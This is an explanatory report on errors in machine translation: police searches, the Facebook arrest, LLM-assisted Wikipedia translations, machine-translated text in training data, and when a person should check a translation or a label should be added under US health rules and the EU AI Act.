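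On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and used Google Translate on a laptop to talk to him. It translated "Can I search the car?" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* means "to look for", so the question was closer to "Can I look for the car?" A clearer translation would have used *registrar*, "to search". Cruz-Zamora said yes, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. On 4 June 2018, a federal court ruled that Cruz-Zamora had not given sufficiently clear and voluntary consent, so it barred prosecutors from using the evidence.

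A Pennsylvania state trooper stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on 12 December 2018, and the two passed a phone with Google Translate back and forth. The app left some of the driver's Spanish answers untranslated and turned part of another into "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". The trooper almost certainly noticed that something was wrong, but still used the app to ask for consent to a search, even though the police car had professionally translated Spanish consent forms. A court suppressed the evidence, and the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld that decision on 14 December 2021.

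The troopers and drivers knew that a machine was translating, but both misunderstandings still happened because the troopers could not judge the Spanish and the drivers could not compare it with the English. That knowledge did help afterwards, because the courts could examine the app's output and ask whether the driver had understood.

A Palestinian who worked in construction in the West Bank posted a picture on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook automatically translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, and in October 2017 Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to The Professional Interpreter, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original caption. The police released him after discovering the mistake, and Facebook apologised.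 Martindale and Carpuat cite a report of the arrest in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

It is unclear whether the officers realised they were reading a machine translation. They may have known that the worker wrote in Arabic but not considered that the Hebrew could be wrong. "Attack them" was a clear phrase, unlike the garbled answer in Pennsylvania, and the bulldozer seemed to confirm it.

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, ended an AI subtitle service that relied on Google Translate in February 2025, after a mistake over the name of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. Viewers could easily take the subtitles for NHK's own wording, and in a territorial dispute the choice of name implies a position.

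Four well-known cases cannot show how often such mistakes happen. They probably also under-represent errors in text that nobody recognises as a translation, because readers who don't suspect a translation have no reason to look for the original.

### Translated articles on Wikipedia

Wikipedia readers can easily mistake a machine translation for original writing. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of LLMs. The translators publish under their own accounts and disclose on their user pages that they are paid, but someone reading an article is unlikely to look there.

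OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, described a study of this work in *Ten thousand translated articles* (April 2026). In late 2025, OKA tracked the corrections translators made to AI drafts of 119 articles in ten language pairs. The translators changed 27% of the AI text before publication. Of their corrections, 74% dealt with problems the AI had introduced and 26% with weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

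That last figure is a share of the errors, not of the sentences. The study's count also excludes any errors that the translators missed, and OKA was evaluating its own project. Even so, Zimmermann concluded that nobody should publish such drafts without review.

By then, Wikipedia editors had found serious faults in some of the published articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the La Bourdonnayes, a French noble family, that cited a page of a book for the family's origins. The page did not mention the family. In an article on the 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material. Other articles contained swapped sources or extra sentences with no source. Readers would probably trust a sentence more if it cited a precise page number.

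Some of these faults were not translation errors. In the worst case, according to Zimmermann, a translator added material that was not in the source, and the AI draft made the bad addition easier to overlook.

In early 2026, the editors restricted OKA's translators but did not ban them. A translator who receives four justified warnings within six months about content that fails verification will be blocked if editors find another example. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. English Wikipedia has since banned nearly all LLM-written content, but the ban does not cover translations. OKA has told its translators to check every claim against its source, and it has begun using a second LLM to compare each translation with the original.

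Zimmermann says editors flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles for such problems. But editors can only flag what they have checked, so the true share could be higher. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, found several errors by checking the first few translations on a list.

The time available for checking also matters. The 119 articles in OKA's study took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. An OKA job advertisement that 404 Media quotes offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length. At 40 hours, that allows two to eight hours per article. Zimmermann replied that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota, and that some of the problem articles came from people who worked unusually fast.

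Smaller Wikipedia editions have fewer people to find mistakes. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) reports an audit of 889 Wikipedia articles in many languages. The audit flagged 13.3% as the work of bots or Wikipedia's own translation tool, which has offered Google's neural translation since 2019. The share was 41.5% in Swahili, 15% in Hindi and 13% in Vietnamese, but 7% or less in most European languages. These figures do not measure how much translation went unchecked, because a person may have corrected an article made with the tool, and the audit would miss text pasted in from another service.

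In 2025, volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Nobody has confirmed that estimate by checking a random sample. If it is roughly right, someone who looks up a topic in one of these languages is about as likely to find raw machine output as an article that a person wrote or checked. Students may learn wrong words from the uncorrected translations, and developers may collect them as training data.

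### From a published page to training data

Biased translations can reach later systems without anyone intending it. For example, a company might translate its staff profiles from English into Spanish with a system that uses the masculine form of "engineer" by default.

1. The company publishes the Spanish page without a label.
2. Other websites copy the page or translate it into more languages, and the engineer is now a man in those languages too.
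3. A program that collects web pages for AI training saves all the copies as ordinary text.
4. A new system trains on them, and the masculine form becomes slightly more likely.

This could strengthen a bias, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60% of the doctors in human writing are men, and a translation system that always picks the more likely form makes every doctor a man. If a fifth of the next system's training examples about doctors come from such translations, the share of men rises to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. If 20% of nurses in human writing are men and the system makes them all women, the same mix lowers the share of male nurses to 16%.

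The size of this effect depends on how much machine-translated text developers collect and how much of it they remove. A slur or a mistranslated idiom could spread in the same way.

### How much of the web is machine-translated

The main estimate comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), which grouped 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages with their translations. Every sentence had a match in at least one other language, and 57.1% belonged to groups covering three or more languages.

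This figure covers only sentences that have a translation, so it is not the share of the whole web that is machine-translated. In the largest languages, most sentences have no translation. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation anywhere in the collection, and some of those were originals rather than translations.

The evidence that machines produced most of the translations in the larger groups is indirect. On a COMET quality estimation metric, translations in groups of two languages averaged 74.5 points, and those in groups of eight or more averaged 68.3. Few publishers would pay people for poor translations of the same text into eight languages. Such metrics are imperfect, but the known bias of some towards machine output over human translations would make this gap look smaller.

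Sentences in the ten languages with the least text in the collection belonged to groups averaging 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation accounts for a large part of all web text in smaller languages, though they could not calculate the share for the 36 smallest.

Conversation and opinion also made up 22.5% of the English sentences with one translation and 40.1% of those in eight or more languages. When the researchers looked up a sample of the sentences in eight or more languages, most came from low-quality articles on topics such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written in English, probably to earn money from advertising. A model that learns a small language from translations of such articles may therefore learn a narrow range of subjects as well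 as translation errors.

The web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before LLMs made fluent translation widely available, so the share could be quite different now.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a large collection of web text that developers used to train the multilingual model mT5. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine translations, because their web addresses marked them as one of many automatic versions of the same site. The count would have missed machine translations without such an address. Another 21.9% of the documents were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet.

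### What later models have inherited

It is therefore well established that machine-translated text gets into training data. Sometimes developers add it deliberately, as the title of *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) indicates. There is less evidence about how it affects the models.

Translation systems can learn errors from bad training examples. When Costa-jussà and colleagues removed sentence pairs with mismatched insults from the training data, their systems added far fewer insults. But the experiment did not establish how many of the bad pairs were machine translations.

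*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of translation in text that LLMs wrote directly in other languages. Translated text tends to differ from original writing in small ways, such as how often common words appear. For example, *auch* ("also") is more common in original German than in translated German. The researchers trained a classifier on European Parliament speeches, some originally in the language and some translated into it by people, then had two LLMs write similar speeches.

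The classifier labelled 60.2% of the German texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash as translations, and 37.6% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. People were less suspicious of Gemini's writing than the classifier was. A German speaker who judged a small sample of single sentences labelled none of Gemini's as translated, but 37.5% of Llama's, almost the same share as the classifier. In Spanish, the figure was 28.6% for both models. (The judges were members of the research team, though they did not know where each sentence came from.)

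Valentini and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned these habits from translated text in their training data, or may process other languages partly through English, but their experiment cannot show which. The results for other languages do not resolve this either. The models' texts resembled translations less in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, and the researchers suggest that the models may have seen less translated text in Greek and Pashto. That fits poorly with the finding by Thompson and colleagues that smaller languages tend to have more translated text. The Pashto comparison is also less reliable because some of the Wikipedia articles used as original Pashto may themselves have been translations.

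Text that resembles a translation does not necessarily inherit translation errors. None of these studies measured whether machine-translated web text made a later model more likely to turn female doctors into men or to translate idioms word for word. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the machine-translated text and one with human writing in its place, and compare their errors. Without such a test, the warning by Rescigno and colleagues that biased translations will worsen the imbalance in later systems is plausible but unproven.

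Machine-written text can also distort tests of translation systems. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates that LLMs have affected about 1% of the text in some categories of Wikipedia articles. Some of these tests take their material from Wikipedia, so LLM wording there could inflate systems' scores and change their ranking.

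## Deciding when a person must check and when to label

Readers who can't spot a translation error rely on someone else to check for it. But having a person check every machine translation would cost more than most texts are worth. Whether a person must check a translation or a label is enough depends mainly on how much harm a critical error could do.

### Four questions to ask first

1. **What would the worst plausible error cost?** The answer depends on the sentence as well as the type of document. A menu is low-risk until it lists allergens.
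2. **Can the reader check the source or ask again?** A colleague in a chat can reply "Do you mean Tuesday?" A patient reading a leaflet at home may not know there is anything to ask.
3. **Can the act be undone?** A shop can refund a purchase, but nobody can take back a dose.
4. **What is the alternative?** It may be a translator tomorrow, an interpreter by phone in ten minutes, or no translation at all.

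If the worst error would do little harm or be easy to correct, the text can go out unchecked with a label. If an error could do serious, irreversible harm, a qualified translator should check the text before anyone acts on it. When such a text can't wait and no translator or interpreter is available, machine translation may be better than no translation, but someone should check it as soon as possible.

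| Text | Worst plausible error | Chance to put it right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about a meeting | Someone misses it | Either person can ask again | No check |
| Customer reviews in an online shop | A bad purchase | The shop accepts returns | Label, no check |
| Allergens on a menu | A severe reaction | Little, once the guest has eaten | Translator checks first |
| Hospital discharge instructions | A wrong dose | Little, once the patient is at home | Translator checks first |
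| Asylum statement | A rejected claim | Perhaps an appeal, months later | Translator checks first |
| A paramedic's urgent questions | Wrong treatment | Follow-up questions and gestures | Use now, check afterwards |

The fourth question is easy to skip. The Pennsylvania trooper who relied on Google Translate to ask for consent to a search had a professionally translated form in the car.

### The case for unchecked use and the case against

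The US Department of Justice's memo *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) recommends that federal agencies consider AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate with people who know little English. It also encourages agencies to consider running some services only in English, so its argument is more about cost than access.

Doctors have a stronger argument about access. Patients often can't remember what to do at home from an interpreter's spoken explanation alone, and a machine translation gives them something in writing. A patient going home at three in the morning may otherwise get written instructions only in English. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) surveyed 65 physicians in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* and found that 17% used Google Translate for discharge instructions every month and 14% used it more often.

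The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sees opportunities in AI but requires human review of critical documents. In a 2024 letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, the HHS Office for Civil Rights warns that irresponsible use could harm the rights of the people they serve. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 evaluation of Google Translate on emergency department instructions, in which 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones risked clinically significant harm. The service has changed since, so these are not current rates.

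The two police searches and the rejected asylum applications described earlier show a similar danger in law.

Supporters of machine translation often compare it with no translation, while opponents compare it with a qualified translator. Both can be right about the same hospital, because a translator may be available at some times and not at others.

### Checks for someone who can't read the translation

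| Check | How it works | An error it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | A system translates the output into the source language again | "My doctor is tired" becomes *Mein Arzt ist müde* and then "My doctor is tired", although the doctor is a woman |
| Second system | The user compares two translations, or asks an LLM to criticise the first | A masculine default that both systems share |
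| Quality estimation | A program scores the translation or highlights suspect words | A literal idiom, which some scorers prefer to a correct one |
| Questions and answers | A model writes questions about the source, then answers them from the source and from a back-translation | Anything the questions don't cover |
| Qualified translator | A person with proven skill in both languages compares the texts | A slip that reads naturally, or a term from an unfamiliar field |

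Back-translation is particularly weak at catching many of the errors in earlier sections. If "He got cold feet" becomes *tuvo pies fríos*, translating it back may well produce "He got cold feet", which matches the original even though the Spanish is wrong. German *du* and *Sie* both become "you" in English, so back-translation doesn't show whether the right one was used. It can also introduce an error of its own and make a good translation look bad.

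Agreement between two systems is weak evidence that a translation is correct when both have the same biases. DeepL and Google Translate both translated the Finnish pronoun as "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse.

### How many harmful errors physicians caught

Mehandru and colleagues tested back-translation and quality estimation on Google Translate's Chinese translations of 28 English sentences from real discharge instructions. They deliberately included many sentences likely to cause errors. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was accurate and how much harm it could do.

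The 65 participants, who knew no Chinese, first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient. They then decided again, 35 with a back-translation and 30 with a quality estimate in words, such as "The translation retains most of the meaning of the source." The table shows how many made the right decision on some of the sentences.

| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
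|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs, with a week of clonazepam as a "bridge" | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics at the stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A vasovagal response made you faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Don't drink or drive while taking Norco, a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
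| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Across the six sentences with at least moderate risk, back-translation led to the right decision 87% of the time and quality estimation 46%. The full set had nine such sentences, so the averages for all nine may differ. Quality estimation gave two of the nine its top label, which described the meaning to physicians as consistent with the source.

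Quality estimation did better than back-translation on a score of overall performance that added points for right decisions and subtracted them for wrong ones, in proportion to how sure the physician was. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation. With back-translation it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not a significant change. Quality estimation helped physicians accept good translations. Back-translation helped them reject bad ones, which matters more for discharge instructions because rejecting a good translation usually only causes a delay.

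The study tested one language pair and a 2023 version of Google Translate. The physicians were also told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to hand over a doubtful translation.

### Four kinds of help for ordinary users

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe and half needed a bilingual reviewer, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Participants decided once without help and once with one of four kinds of help.

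| Help | Right decisions with help | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| LLM's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

For an instruction to take tablets after meals, the question might be "When should the patient take the tablets?" If the answer from the back-translation is "before meals", the user can see the problem without knowing Spanish. Questions and answers did significantly better than highlights and explanations, but their lead over back-translation could be due to chance.

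Highlights were the only kind of help that did not significantly improve decisions. They marked words in the Spanish text, which participants couldn't read. The explanations came from Llama 3 70B, an older LLM. Participants rated them just as helpful as the questions and answers, even though the explanations more often led them to abandon a correct decision.

With most kinds of help, participants were still worse at recognising bad translations than good ones. Even with the best method, they made the wrong decision nearly a quarter of the time. The researchers created the errors by altering human translations, so the figures may not apply to the mistakes current systems make.

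Someone with no translator available can combine these methods by back-translating the text, then asking specific questions about doses, dates, names and the word "not". A different system for the back-translation may be less likely to undo the first system's mistake and so hide it. The sender has to do this checking, because a patient who has only the Chinese version and reads no English can't.

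### What a partial check leaves behind

A check that catches most errors can still leave many in a long text. As a hypothetical example, suppose a discharge leaflet has 400 sentences, the system makes a critical error in 0.5% of them, and a check catches 60% of the errors.

- Errors before the check: 400 × 0.005 = 2 per leaflet
- Errors left: 2 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8 per leaflet
- Errors left in 1,000 leaflets, each translated separately: 0.8 × 1,000 = 800

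If the errors are independent, about 55% of the leaflets still contain at least one (1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰). The check would have to catch 99.5% of the errors to leave only ten in 1,000 leaflets.

If the hospital translates one standard leaflet and prints 1,000 copies, the expected number of errors in the text is still 0.8, but every patient gets the same ones. A translator needs to check only one text to protect all 1,000 patients. Human review is therefore easiest to justify for text that a hospital uses repeatedly. Review can still cost more for texts about women, because correcting gender takes longer in them.

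### The US health-care rule

The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* gives the text of the US rule as of 20 July 2026. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money, among others. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
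- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The third condition covers idioms as well as medical terms, so few discharge instructions would go without review. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages, be able to handle any specialised vocabulary, and follow professional ethics, so a bilingual employee does not automatically qualify.

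In its letter, which explains the rule but is not binding, the office accepts that an emergency crew may have to use machine translation when no other help is available. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. Where the rule requires no review, the office tells organisations to warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

A federal court struck down the gender-identity provisions of the wider regulation in October 2025. In June 2026, HHS announced that it would keep enforcing the protections the ruling did not affect, including those against discrimination based on national origin. The Justice Department's memo didn't remove the review requirement either. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the memo applies only to federal agencies and doesn't change the duties of organisations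 that receive federal funds.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Two of its duties could affect translated text, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat them differently.

Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Systems that leave the meaning of the input substantially unchanged are exempt, and the guidelines list AI translation of text as an example of this exemption.

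The other duty falls on organisations that use AI to generate or alter text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. They must disclose the use of AI unless a person has reviewed the text and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines' examples of exempt text include an article translated with AI support, where a person has reviewed the translation. This implies that an unreviewed translation of the same article needs a label, although the guidelines don't say so directly.

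A health authority that posts an unreviewed translation of a vaccine notice would probably have to label it. A letter to one patient, an internal memo or a novel would not need a label under this rule. Text that an organisation published before 2 August 2026 is also exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

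Neither a spelling check nor a check by another AI system counts as human review. The reviewer must know the subject and check the facts. However, the guidelines don't mention knowledge of the source language, so an editor who reads only the translation might claim to have reviewed it. The US health-care rule avoids this problem by requiring a qualified translator.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. The European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines' content on 20 July and planned to adopt them formally once they were available in every EU language.

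### Wikipedia

English Wikipedia exempts translations from its ban on LLM-written content. The warnings and blocks for the Open Knowledge Association's translators, described earlier, come only after publication, so readers may see the errors first.

### What a label can do

There is little direct evidence on how labels affect trust in translations. The two experiments on fluency and trust described earlier suggest that knowing a machine was involved isn't enough to make readers notice errors, but neither compared the same translation with and without a label.

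A label could also lower trust in good translations. The readers of machine-translated novels usually assumed that a person had produced whichever version they preferred, so a label might have led some of them to judge the same text more harshly, though the experiment didn't test this.

A label is more useful if it helps the reader decide what to do next. A reader who sees only "machine-translated" can't tell whether anyone has checked the text, and "human-reviewed" could mean a quick spelling check. A better label for a hospital leaflet would be: "DeepL translated this leaflet from English on 3 December 2026. Ana Ruiz, a medical translator, compared all of it with the English on 4 December. The English original is on page 2."

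If nobody has checked the translation against the original, the label should state that plainly and give a contact for questions. The Department of Justice also wants federal translations to carry a note that the English version is authoritative. This note settles which text counts in a dispute, but it doesn't help a reader who knows no English.

The label belongs at the top of the text, where readers will see it before they act. A notice in the terms of use, or on a translator's profile page as with the Wikipedia articles, is too easy to miss. The label also has to be in the reader's language. A qualified translator can translate the standard wording once, so that the label itself contains no machine errors.
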